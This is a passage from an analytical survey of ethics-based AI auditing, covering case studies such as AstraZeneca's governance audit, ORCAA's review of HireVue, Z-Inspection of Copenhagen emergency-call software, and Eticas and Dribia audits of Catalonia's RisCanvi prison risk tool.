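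Standards also differed between divisions, which ran their own AI governance. Research staff often worked directly with patients or their data, so they thought of risk as harm to patients, and some took "AI ethics" to mean only privacy. Commercial staff thought of financial and contractual risks. Mökander and Floridi recommend checking compliance the same way in every division, but letting each adapt the open-ended search for risks. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) give different advice in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, a companion paper written with three AstraZeneca employees. Because laws vary between countries and sectors, they doubt that a multinational can always hold every division to one compliance standard. They would put all divisions through a common risk audit that allows for local reasons.

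Systems from outside suppliers were even harder to audit. The auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned their training data, but when a partner had trained the system, neither the auditors nor AstraZeneca could get a full answer. One employee had asked a partner for the data and did not receive it. If a company audits only the systems it builds, managers can avoid scrutiny by outsourcing risky work.

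Much of the effort went into telling people that the principles existed. AstraZeneca spent more than six months writing them and another year spreading them through the business, yet during the audit parts of the company still hadn't heard of the compliance document. Staff paid more attention when senior executives backed the message and when it explained what would change in their daily work. The approaching audit also helped, because managers started discussing the principles with their teams, and divisions set up procedures to show compliance. But several interviewees worried that the company was focusing too much on preparing for the audit.

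The auditors had no simple measure of success. They asked open questions instead of using a yes-or-no checklist, and Mökander and Floridi thought the most useful moments were when staff and auditors discussed what evidence would show that a model was "fair" or "robust". Such discussions may well improve a developer's judgement, but they also mean that the organisation being audited helped set the criteria it was judged by.

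It is unknown whether auditing made any AI system safer or fairer. Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the difficulties of auditing and did not measure its effects. They acknowledge that an audit of processes alone cannot support claims about how a learning system will affect people over time.

AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctorate, as both researchers disclose. The companion paper states that its team "helped guide and coordinate" the introduction of AI governance at the company, though a footnote describes the two academics as observers. These ties gave them access that few outsiders get. They are also a reason to trust the problems the study reports more than its general optimism about the method, since a sponsor is unlikely to want problems invented.

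### Three layers for language models

AstraZeneca's auditors could ask a project team what its system was for. The developer of a large language model often cannot answer that question, because other companies build the model into products the developer has never seen. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes linked audits of the developer, the model and each product, using criteria that include law, technical standards and ethical principles. The paper draws on 126 documents and more than 20 interviews.

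| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | The developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility | The model's abilities and limits, and its training data | A product's purpose and its effects on people and the environment |
| When | Before release | After initial training, before release | Before launch and continuously afterwards |
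| Access needed | Staff, premises, internal documents and training data | The model's parameters and training data | Often only inputs, outputs and public documents |
| Who sees the results | Mainly the developer's management, with extracts for regulators and companies that use the model | The developer and companies that use the model | The public, at least in summary |

In the governance audit, the auditor checks the developer's management systems, documents how the developer built the model, and identifies who is responsible for what. The model audit covers at least performance, robustness against unexpected or hostile inputs, how hard it is to extract personal data from the model, and truthfulness. One truthfulness test has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but a high score does not show that a model is reliable in a specialised field. Mökander and colleagues leave discrimination mostly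 to the application audit because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and jurisdiction.

The proposal depends on each auditor using the others' results. Suppose a hospital builds an advice service for patients on a model it has bought, and the model audit has found that the model often gets drug doses wrong. The application auditor checks that the hospital's designers knew this and prevented the service from answering questions about doses. After launch, records of the service's mistakes go back to the model's developer, and the next governance audit checks that the developer has a procedure for acting on them. If the developer doesn't share the model audit, the hospital has to discover the dosing errors itself, perhaps through a patient's report.

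Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every developer and use application audits more selectively. They insist on external auditors, because a company's management can ignore internal ones, but they require the developer's active cooperation. They do not decide who the auditors should be. The scheme does not cover some harms, such as translators losing their work to a model that functions as intended.

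Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, takes up the three layers but would put most of the effort into the last. Pinacho-Davidson argues that companies that rent a model cannot demand to inspect its developer, whereas a finished product has known users and falls under a particular country's laws. The auditor would first probe the model with automated hostile conversations, and would rate a dangerous answer as more severe if it appears in ordinary conversation than if it takes an elaborate trick to produce. The auditor would then use knowledge of the product's users and the organisation's rules to test the product and estimate the risk in that setting. The product would also generate a digitally signed record of how it reached each important answer.

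Mökander and colleagues had already argued that application audits are not enough, because an auditor who sees only the finished product can do little about how the developer sourced its training data. Pinacho-Davidson is probably right about what a customer can do today, but that is a poor reason for legislators to give up on developers. Starting in 2028, the Illinois law will require something close to a governance audit of the largest developers.

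*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a tool for keeping the record of development, which is one part of the governance audit. The tool logs technical changes alongside human decisions, such as who approved a dataset or a release and on what conditions, in a store that reveals tampering. If staff enter their decisions, the log would be better evidence than their memories. The tool is a proof of concept and Pinacho-Davidson's framework is a proposal, so neither shows how a complete three-layer audit would work in practice.

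### Who chooses the principles?

The main objection to ethics-based auditing is that an organisation can choose the principles it is audited against. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They describe "ethics shopping" as mixing and matching principles from different sources to justify what an organisation already does, and "ethics bluewashing" as making unsubstantiated claims to appear more ethical than it is. An audit could make both worse by giving outside approval to principles the organisation was never likely to break.

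Organisations can choose from many sets of ethical principles. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites a review that identified 84 published frameworks, but finds little evidence that such frameworks have changed how developers design AI systems. It also cites surveys in which developers understood at least some of the ethical issues but felt pressure to put performance and innovation first.

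Mökander and colleagues reply that an audit makes it possible to check an organisation's commitments. The organisation has to state its principles clearly and in public, where others can criticise the choice, and support its claims with evidence. The researchers do not promise good outcomes, because an audit helps only if the principles are justifiable and the organisation is sincere. They also want regulators to keep the final power to impose sanctions, by authorising independent agencies to do the audits.

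Publishing the principles is a reasonable answer to ethics shopping, because anyone can read the list and notice what is missing. It is a weaker answer to bluewashing, because an outsider who cannot read the audit report has to take the company's word that it followed the principles. Mökander (2023) concedes in a doctoral thesis that claims to have audited a system are hard to verify without a shared understanding of the method, and may do more harm than good by giving a false sense of security.

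The AstraZeneca study offers some support to both sides. The company published its principles a year before the audit, and they resemble the five on which most frameworks agree, so there is no sign that it chose easy ones. The audit also prompted managers to turn the principles into procedures, much as the theory predicts. But AstraZeneca decided what counted as AI, the business chose the projects for close review, and staff helped determine what would count as evidence of fairness. A company with these choices has little need to pick easy principles, because it can adopt a demanding one and interpret it leniently. For example, the hiring tool that selects twice as many men as women would pass or fail a fairness audit depending on the definition of fairness.

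The audit made it easier for AstraZeneca's managers to check the company's commitments. Patients and trial participants gained no comparable way to check them, because the results were meant for people inside the company. The study is therefore fair evidence that an ethics-based audit can prompt a large organisation to act, but it provides no evidence that such an audit deters false claims to the public.

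Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, argue that practitioners struggle to apply principles such as justice in their daily work. They propose judging AI tools instead by their effect on people's capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. The auditor would examine the conditions that let someone benefit from a tool. In one of their examples, a bicycle greatly extends what a person can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but may do nothing for someone in a desert. Similarly, an accurate medical tool may not help patients who cannot get the treatment it recommends.

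Ratti and Graves base their approach on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities. They read her as saying that nobody may remove an item from the list, so a company that had agreed to use it would have less room to pick convenient principles than one that chose freely. Nussbaum also holds that everyone should have a minimum level of each capability, but Ratti and Graves admit that this level is unclear, so someone would still have to decide what level an audit requires.

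## Ethics reviews of a single system by experts and stakeholders

AstraZeneca's auditors reviewed how the company governs AI and did not test its software. Other ethics-based auditors examine one system in one setting, relying on experts or stakeholders to work out whom it could harm and how badly.

### The ethical matrix

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded the audit firm ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing) in 2016. Its main tool is the ethical matrix, a grid with a row for each stakeholder group and a column for each concern. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), a statement to a US Senate forum, describes three steps. The auditor first defines the use case, meaning who uses the system, on whom, and to decide what. The auditor then asks each group how the system could fail or succeed for them, and finally measures the concerns and decides which are most urgent.

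*Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article by ORCAA's staff in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains the ratings. A cell is red if the system could severely harm that group or break a hard constraint such as a law, yellow if it raises a lesser worry, and green if it raises none. The rating reflects how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. A subgroup with its own concerns gets its own row.

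A hypothetical county uses a program to screen claims for a housing allowance. The program flags claims that look false, and the county withholds payment until a caseworker checks them, which takes six weeks.

| | The program flags an honest claim | The program misses a false claim | Nobody can explain a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants with one steady job | Yellow: most can cover the delay from wages | Green: no effect on them | Yellow: they can't correct a mistake |
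| Claimants with several short jobs | Red: six weeks without payment could mean eviction | Green: no effect on them | Yellow: they can't correct a mistake |
| Caseworkers | Yellow: needless checks take up their time | Yellow: managers may blame them | Yellow: they have no answer for claimants |
| The county | Yellow: complaints and appeals | Yellow: lost money | Red: the law requires it to give reasons |

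To test a cell, the auditor has to turn it into a question with a measurable answer. In a note to the OECD, ORCAA suggests writing each harm as a sentence that begins "It would be a problem if". For the red cell in the second row, it would be a problem if the program flagged honest claims from people with several short jobs much more often than honest claims from people with steady jobs. The measure is then:

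false-flag rate = honest claims flagged ÷ all honest claims

The auditor sets a limit in advance, such as a difference of five percentage points between the groups. To find out which claims are honest, caseworkers have to check a random sample that includes claims the program let through.

Suppose the sample has 2,000 honest claims from people with steady jobs, of which the program flagged 104 (5.2%), and 500 from people with short jobs, of which it flagged 81 (16.2%). The gap is 11 points, so the program fails. The county objects that the second group sends in worse paperwork, and the figures support this. In both groups, the program flagged 3% of honest claims with complete paperwork and 25% of those with something missing, but 60% of the second group's claims had something missing, compared with 10% of the first group's.

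The result now depends on whether missing paperwork is a fair reason to hold up a payment. Someone with five employers has to collect five sets of payslips, so the county could be penalising people for the kind of work they do. ORCAA calls this stage "Explainable Fairness" and considers the choice of legitimate factors a question of ethics and policy that statistics cannot settle. In Colorado, where ORCAA helped the state's insurance regulator, a draft rule says life insurers may allow for factors such as age, tobacco use and policy size when they compare prices and refusals between races.

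### ORCAA's review of HireVue

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews. In November 2019 the privacy group EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the company's "opaque, proprietary algorithm" (EPIC, *In re HireVue*). HireVue hired ORCAA, which did its review in April and May 2020.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one HireVue product, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. Candidates answered questions on video and played psychometric games, and the software scored them on eight qualities, such as adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates advanced to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest. The audit did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue builds around a client's own measures, such as sales.

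ORCAA spoke to HireVue's data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff. Outside the company, it consulted one organisation representing neuro-atypical candidates, two representing minority candidates, a client and a researcher on AI fairness. It entered their concerns in an ethical matrix, asked which of them would be a "dealbreaker" for someone, and worked with HireVue to list tasks for each priority.

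One concern led HireVue to change its software. The company was setting aside about 5 per cent of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and began scoring them by algorithm, which removed the difference in rates. The report does not establish whether these candidates get better or worse results from the algorithm than they did from a person.

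ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but the evidence for this was thin. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* criticises ORCAA for relying on HireVue's documents without analysing its data or testing its models. ORCAA states that it took HireVue's word on whether the company had carried out the remedies. It also considered accuracy only in the limited sense of whether the software predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. This leaves open whether those scores predict job performance, and Raji and colleagues list HireVue among companies that critics accuse of focusing on fairness at the expense of such questions. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) proposes a different matrix for hiring tools, designed to expose the assumptions that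 justify using them at all.

The public dispute was about how HireVue described the review. In its press release, HireVue (2021) said ORCAA had audited "a representative use case". ORCAA wrote in its report that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, because ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging one. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that critics widely called the announcement a PR stunt. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a firm that monitors algorithms, said HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing and was undermining the whole field.

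HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that the company had been open to a broader audit but ORCAA had asked for a single use case. She said they had chosen one that overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. HireVue also pointed out that it had published the report, although readers had to sign a legal agreement first, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment.

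The report contradicts the press release on the word "representative". But HireVue accurately quoted the sentence about working "as advertised", and ORCAA bears some responsibility for wording that went further than its evidence. A review of a rival company, Pymetrics, shows what auditors can do with more access. According to Brookings, researchers from Northeastern University examined seven of the company's models using source code, representative data and invented test cases. Pymetrics paid for that work too, through a grant delivered before the results were known.

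### Z-Inspection in Copenhagen

Z-Inspection gives more of the work to a mixed panel of experts. Its standard is the guidelines for "trustworthy AI" published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission set up. The guidelines contain four principles and seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability.

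Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, applied the method to software that monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen. Dispatchers there had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and a patient's chance of survival falls by roughly 10 per cent with each minute without resuscitation. The software transcribes the calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects patterns such as a caller reporting blue lips and unconsciousness. The emergency service began using it in autumn 2020.

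The panel worked in the following order:

1. **Set-up.** The organisers checked for conflicts of interest and assembled philosophers, clinicians, lawyers, social scientists, engineers and patient representatives. About 30 people took part in the assessment. They also decided how much of the surrounding emergency service to include.
2. **Usage scenarios.** In workshops with the software's owner, the panel described who is involved in a call, what each person wants, and what happens from the first ring to the ambulance's arrival.
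3. **Issues and tensions.** Panel members listed ethical, technical and legal problems in their own words, including cases where two values conflict.
4. **Mapping.** They matched each problem to the EU principles and requirements, which forced people from different disciplines to agree on a common vocabulary.
5. **Verification and advice.** The method ends with checking claims against evidence, making recommendations and, where needed, monitoring the system over time. Zicari and colleagues left the verification to a later paper.

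Through the scenarios, the panel found a problem that testing the model alone would have missed. On 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, the software had recognised cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers, taking a median of 44 seconds compared with 54. But in a randomised trial on 5,242 calls, dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who did not see them. The trial's results came out after the software was in service.

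The panel suggested that dispatchers might distrust the alerts, tire of false ones or find them too easy to overlook, since dispatchers had helped design them. It connected this problem to human agency and oversight. The paper does not test these hypotheses. The panel also noted that the software had been trained only on Danish calls and did worse with other languages and heavy dialects, a matter of non-discrimination. It recorded under transparency that dispatchers could not see why an alert had appeared and that callers did not know software was monitoring the call.

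The most difficult tension was whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. The software catches more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do, so Zicari and colleagues reason that letting dispatchers overrule it will probably lead to more deaths. That reasoning is incomplete because only about one alert in five was correct, and Zicari and colleagues also warn that false alarms can take help away from other patients. Someone would have to estimate that harm before making the alerts binding.

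The panel was only partly independent. It excluded the vendor and signed no confidentiality agreement, so it could not examine the model, although it reproduced the trial's findings from anonymised data. However, the paper calls the exercise a "self-assessment" made jointly with the software's owner, and the researcher who led the software project co-wrote the paper.

Teams still use the method. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) applies it to a tool that predicts diabetes from genetic data. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) recommends it as preparation for legal compliance. The paper also says the method improves systems and increases trust, but the evidence it cites is work by Zicari, who developed the method.

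### Moral dilemmas for language models

Some researchers audit the ethics of language models by giving them moral dilemmas. They describe a situation, ask each model to judge a proposed action, repeat the question many times and compare the models' answers. The method needs only black-box access and can produce thousands of answers cheaply.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, January 2026) tested whether models' answers to ethical dilemmas change with the wording. It gave 14 dilemmas to 16 models, with 30 samples for each wording. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree that he "should rob the store" or, in another version, "should not". A third version said he should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store, which changes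 more than the negation.

Elkins and Chun counted either agreement with "should" or disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the act. They measured instability as the highest endorsement rate under any wording minus the lowest. For four small open models, the combined rate rose from 24 per cent under "should" to 77 per cent under "should not" and 100 per cent under the third wording, a swing of 76 points. For the eight US commercial models, it rose from 25 to 34 to 57 per cent. Any two models agreed 73 per cent of the time under "should" but only 59 per cent under "should not".

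The small models agreed with 24 per cent of the "should" statements and 23 per cent of the "should not" statements, so they mostly rejected whatever they were shown. The scoring counted half of those rejections as endorsements, so the figure of 100 per cent does not mean that the models favoured robbery. Two people read a sample of 198 answers and found that 39 of the 102 apparent endorsements (38 per cent) were not endorsements. In 25 of those 39, the model's reasoning opposed the act. By their coding, endorsement across all the models was 34 per cent under "should", 26 per cent under "should not" and 42 per cent under the third wording. The models are inconsistent, but much of the large swing between wordings comes from the yes-or-no format, which other dilemma tests also use.

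Even if the test were scored perfectly, an auditor would learn little from it about effects on people. Elkins and Chun chose dilemmas with no agreed answer, so they could measure whether a model was consistent but not whether it was right. A model that recommended robbery under every wording would get a perfect score for stability. They also required models to give a verdict before their reasons, whereas a person seeking advice can explain the situation, argue and ask again. They state that they measured expressed opinions, not how models follow instructions in use. To learn about harm, an auditor would need to know who asks such questions, what the model tells them over a whole conversation, and whether they act on it. Newer models may also answer differently from those tested.

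### How far to trust a panel

A second panel might well reach different conclusions. Elkins and Chun's two coders had training and a written codebook but still disagreed about the model's stance in 18 per cent of answers. Deciding what could go wrong in an emergency service is much more open-ended, so panels would probably differ more. Neither the HireVue report nor the Copenhagen paper compares its findings with those of a second, independent group. Auditors could check how much panels differ by giving two of them the same documents and keeping them apart until both had finished.

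Differences between the panels' lists of problems would do little harm, because an auditor could combine the lists and check more problems. Differences in ratings are more serious, since a cell cannot be both red and yellow. This is a reason to rely on a panel more for questions than for verdicts. An auditor can check the Copenhagen panel's concern about language against call records, regardless of who raised it. But readers who cannot see the evidence for the verdict "work as advertised" have to trust the people who gave it.

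The choice of stakeholders also affects what a review finds. ORCAA's list for HireVue includes organisations that represent candidates but no candidates themselves, although Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had interviewed some. The organisation representing neuro-atypical candidates had reviewed interview questions for HireVue before the audit, so it knew the product well but was also HireVue's partner. Affected people can take a larger part through workshops of their own.

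In their article, ORCAA's staff acknowledge that auditors cannot find a representative for every perspective and may not know at first who all the stakeholders are. They still claim that an audit with their methods could have avoided the failure of Tessa, a chatbot that gave harmful diet advice before an American eating disorders charity withdrew it in 2023. Their sketch of a matrix for Tessa has a red cell for that harm, but they drew it after the event and imagined the stakeholders' concerns themselves. The example therefore shows how to record a known danger, but it does not show that the matrix would have revealed the danger in time.

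Neither method provides a way to rank principles when they conflict. Two red cells in a matrix can call for opposite remedies. For example, the invented county could explain its flags only by switching to a simpler program that wrongly flags more people. ORCAA leaves such decisions to the organisation's leaders, within the law. In Copenhagen, the software's designers had prioritised catching cardiac arrests over avoiding false alarms because they thought a missed arrest did more harm. The panel accepted that some balance was necessary but could find no justification for the one the designers had chosen.

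## Interviews, workshops and fieldwork with affected people

The HireVue and Copenhagen reviews relied mostly on experts and on organisations that speak for others. Auditors can also ask the people affected by a system, and the staff who operate it, what happens in practice. Interviews and workshops don't require access to the software, so outsiders can use them even when a company or government refuses to cooperate.

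### The Eticas procedure

Gemma Galdon Clavell's audit firm built software to run New York's bias tests. She takes a very different approach with the Eticas Foundation, which investigates AI systems together with civil society groups and the people they represent. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, divides this work into nine steps, the first six of which are planning.

| Step | What the community does | What the auditor does |
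|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a system | Reports harms, and may bring the case to the auditor | Listens, and checks whether there is any way to get at the system |
| 2. Analyse the context | Describes its experience and tests the auditor's ideas about possible harms | Researches the technology and the policy behind it |
| 3. Map the stakeholders | Helps work out who does what, and who has power over whom | Traces everyone involved, from developers to people indirectly affected |
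| 4. Assess feasibility | Explains how the system behaves from day to day | Lists the data that the auditor can legally obtain |
| 5. Build alliances | Opens its networks to the auditor | Designs the research with community and civil society groups |
| 6. Design the method | Helps settle the questions, the scope and the use of the results | Proposes methods and explains them |
| 7. Collect data | Leads, collaborates, gives interviews or observes, depending on the method | Gathers the data and protects it |
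| 8. Analyse data | Interprets what concerns its own experience, and may lead that part | Does the technical analysis and explains it |
| 9. Recommend changes | Weighs the findings with the auditor and uses them to demand changes | Produces reports, figures and proposed remedies |

The fourth step largely determines the rest, because the data available limit the choice of method. Galdon-Clavell and her colleagues rank seven methods by how much the community takes part. Near the top, community members help design experiments and act as test users. At the bottom, community members only advise and observe while the auditor collects data from a website automatically or reads source code.

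Affected people can sometimes get data that an auditor cannot. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Local groups may also have records that nobody else keeps. When Eticas studied whether ride-hailing apps give Roma neighbourhoods worse prices or service, official records of Roma settlements were lacking, so it located them using a dataset from Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a Roma support organisation. Such groups can also help find participants, as a Down syndrome association did for Eticas's audit of insurance pricing by face scan.

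Eticas advises the auditor and the community to fit the audit to what they plan to do afterwards, such as a lawsuit or a campaign. This is practical, since a court needs different evidence from a newspaper, but it also gives the auditor a reason to look for results that support the plan. Publishing the data and code, as Eticas has begun to do for past audits, lets others check for this bias.

The term "community-led" overstates the community's control over the procedure. The community shares in most decisions and may lead parts of the analysis, but the auditor does the technical work, and under some of the seven methods the community directs very little.

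### Consent and sensitive data

Before collecting personal data, an auditor who follows the Eticas procedure gets each person's written consent. That person should know what data the auditor will collect and why, where and for how long the auditor will store it, and who else will see it. The auditor also identifies data that EU law treats as sensitive, such as ethnicity, health, sexual orientation, political opinions and trade union membership.

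Before sharing anything, the auditor removes names, addresses and workplaces, and replaces exact details with less precise ones, such as an age instead of a date of birth. The auditor also hides extreme values, such as one very high salary, that could identify someone. The public sees only aggregated or synthetic data. Other researchers have to apply for the original records and accept a licence.

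Such rules protect people in large groups better than people in small ones. If a prisoner describes a dispute with the staff, those staff may recognise the prisoner from the story alone, and they may assess the prisoner again within six months.

### RisCanvi: the fieldwork

Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, harm themselves, be violent in prison or break the terms of their sentence. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes a protocol in which staff interview each prisoner every six months and rate them on preset risk factors. A program turns these ratings into a low, medium or high risk. About 750 staff use the tool daily, and about 100 of them are "validators", who decide whether the result fits the information entered. The full version has 43 factors, including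 education, addiction and past violence. When a prisoner applies for parole, the judge typically receives a report that includes the result, according to *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024).

Little information about RisCanvi was public. *Resolució 404/2024* (GAIP, 2024), a ruling by Catalonia's freedom of information commission, records that the transparency group Civio asked the justice department for the tool's technical report in December 2023. Civio complained six weeks later that it had received no answer, and the commission eventually closed the case as moot.

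Eticas therefore worked with Irídia, a group that defends prisoners' civil and political rights. Irídia found people to interview, gained their trust and interviewed them. They included prisoners, a validator, psychologists and social educators who worked in prisons, and lawyers and advocates from outside.

The prisoners knew less about RisCanvi than anyone else Eticas studied, although it affected them most directly. Prison workers said they did not know how it produced its results and did not feel able to contradict them. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports that staff change the result in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

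Other evidence supports parts of this account. CCOO, a union representing prison staff, complained in *RisCanvi i responsabilitats* (2024), published before the audit, that there was no way to know how much each of the 43 factors counted. In 2021, the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, asked the justice department whether it told prisoners about RisCanvi specifically, in addition to the information they get on admission.

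### RisCanvi: the statistics

Eticas also tried to test the tool's predictions. It could not obtain RisCanvi's internal records, so it used public figures on about 3,600 prisoners released in 2015 as a proxy and compared them with RisCanvi's risk factors. It reported "arbitrary correlations" between the factors and concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair enough.

This part of the audit is weaker. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who helped create RisCanvi, told Desmarais that the tool had changed substantially since 2015. Since 2016 it has distinguished more types of reoffending, which he believes leads to fewer false alarms. His objection is fair, even though he is not a neutral critic, because data on prisoners released in 2015 cannot show how well a later version works. Correlations between risk factors are also unsurprising in themselves, since factors such as addiction and unemployment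 often occur together.

A second audit had much better data. The justice department commissioned an outside review in 2023, and the data firm Dribia delivered its report the following January. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) measures the probability that RisCanvi gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen prisoner who reoffended than to one who did not. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The full version of RisCanvi achieved 0.65 for reoffending in general and 0.68 for violent reoffending. Dribia calls these results comparable with those of foreign tools, though the two it cites achieved 0.70 and about 0.75.

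The full version of RisCanvi gave a high rating to 28 per cent of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently and to 10 per cent of those who did not. Dribia mentions a violent reoffending rate of roughly 5 per cent, or 50 in every 1,000 prisoners. At that rate, RisCanvi would rate 14 of the 50 reoffenders as high risk, along with about 94 of the other 950 prisoners. Only about one in eight high ratings would be correct, and the tool would miss 36 of the 50 reoffenders.

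Dribia found no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality in the full version. A shorter screening version underestimated the risk of self-harm more often for women, foreigners and people under 30.

Dribia has better evidence than Eticas on accuracy and bias, but it reviewed only the algorithm's results, not the protocol for acting on them. The interviews are the better source on how people use the tool. Dribia also found that the program had no documentation and that any question about it or change to it depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. This helps explain what prison workers told Eticas, and it means that training alone would not have solved their problem.

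The auditors' independence differed too. The department paid for Dribia's work. Women in AI's *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit* (2024) discloses that the EU's Erasmus+ programme funded the project behind Eticas's audit. It also says that nobody had scrutinised RisCanvi before Eticas, which overlooks Dribia's report. Eticas was already suspicious of RisCanvi before its audit. Galdon Clavell had told El Periódico (2021) that the system could contribute to discrimination by overestimating how dangerous some prisoners were. Eticas has described the purpose of such audits more modestly than its verdict on RisCanvi suggests. Computer Weekly quotes its explanation that they "raise flags" and invite action without all the necessary information.

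The justice department did not reply to Desmarais before publication. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that the department later defended RisCanvi by citing the audit it had commissioned, and that it was working to recalibrate the tool. Government sources put the tool's success rate at 75 to 80 per cent. If they meant the share of correct ratings, this is a poor defence, because when only 5 per cent of prisoners reoffend, a tool that never gave anyone a high rating would be right 95 per cent of the time.

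### A 90-minute workshop on harms to queer people

Interviews usually follow up a suspicion about a particular system. A workshop can start earlier, with people comparing experiences to decide what an auditor should look for. Queer in AI, a group of researchers and practitioners, held one at the EurIPS conference in 2025. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, describe how 16 queer participants split into four groups and gave each group one scenario:

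- a mental health chatbot for queer young people, trained on transcripts of therapy
- a free chatbot that targets advertising using what people confide in it
- a system that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media
- the work of people who label hateful material to train such systems

The groups sorted harms with a scheme first designed for the risks children face online. Content harms come from what a system produces, labels or promotes. Conduct harms come from behaviour it enables, and contact harms from the connections it makes or breaks. Contract harms come from the terms on which people use the system or work for it. Each group had 30 minutes to look for all four kinds at every stage of development, from defining the problem to evaluating the result. The groups then compared their findings.

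The image moderation group asked who had defined "sexually explicit", since a biased definition could lead the system to remove drag performers' pictures even if it applied the definition accurately. The advertising chatbot group worried that the chatbot could show advertisements for conversion therapy to someone who had just come out. Participants discussing the therapy chatbot thought it might keep young people from seeking professional help, but recognised that it could be the safer choice for someone in a hostile home.

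All four groups traced harms back to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. Their agreement is limited evidence because the worksheet asked every group about those stages, and Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that this shared format may have produced the similar answers. They also acknowledge that they did not compare the workshop with a non-participatory audit of the same systems, so they cannot show that the workshop found anything a technical audit would have missed. The paper supports many of the participants' concerns with published research, which makes the concerns more credible but also suggests that a careful reader of that research could have listed some of them.

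The scenarios described types of system rather than actual products. The workshop therefore lacked the concrete target that Birhane and colleagues require of an audit, and it produced no findings about a particular company that it could be asked to address. It is better understood as the harms discovery stage of an audit. To test the concern about drag performers, for instance, an auditor could submit matched pictures to a real platform and count how many it removed.

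### What teachers in Hawai'i noticed

Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many of their teachers now use AI to prepare lessons. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes four one-hour workshops held in March 2025 with 22 educators at two elementary schools on O'ahu, one of which teaches partly in Hawaiian. The educators discussed their concerns, looked at output from ChatGPT and Gemini, and sketched tools they would want for checking it.

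Teachers' local knowledge affected what they counted as an error. One chatbot wrote a maths problem for Honolulu children about picking pineapples. Anyone checking the arithmetic could have noticed that the answer had a child picking 4.8 pineapples. Several teachers found the seemingly local setting offensive because of the role of pineapple plantations in the colonisation of Hawai'i. They would have preferred taro, a crop their pupils know. Another teacher asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year and noticed that it had mixed up two stories about Maui. Teachers also objected to a model's picture of a modern classroom because all the children looked Polynesian. An auditor who only counted how often Hawaiian people appeared would have approved the picture, but one participant thought that about 30 per cent of the pupils at their school were white.

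Tellings of a Hawaiian story or proverb differ, and often no single version is correct, so making a chatbot cite its sources, the usual remedy for unreliability, may not lead a reader to a correct version. Teachers in one workshop wanted to know who had written a source, who had taught that person, and who had taught that person's teacher. Zhao and colleagues designed a browser tool that would show this lineage and let teachers report bad output to a shared database. The tool is only a sketch, so nobody knows yet whether it would help teachers catch more errors.

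The teachers did not all notice the same things. Some saw no bias in the pineapple problem. Participants in one workshop did not recognise the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they could not tell that the AI's picture of it was wrong. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the picture and expected many new arrivals from the mainland to use it without questioning it.

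### From single cases to numbers and causes

One well-documented case, such as ChatGPT confusing the two Maui stories, is enough to prove that a harm exists, regardless of how ChatGPT handles other stories. Interviews are also good evidence of how staff actually use a tool, whereas a manual describes only how they are supposed to use it.

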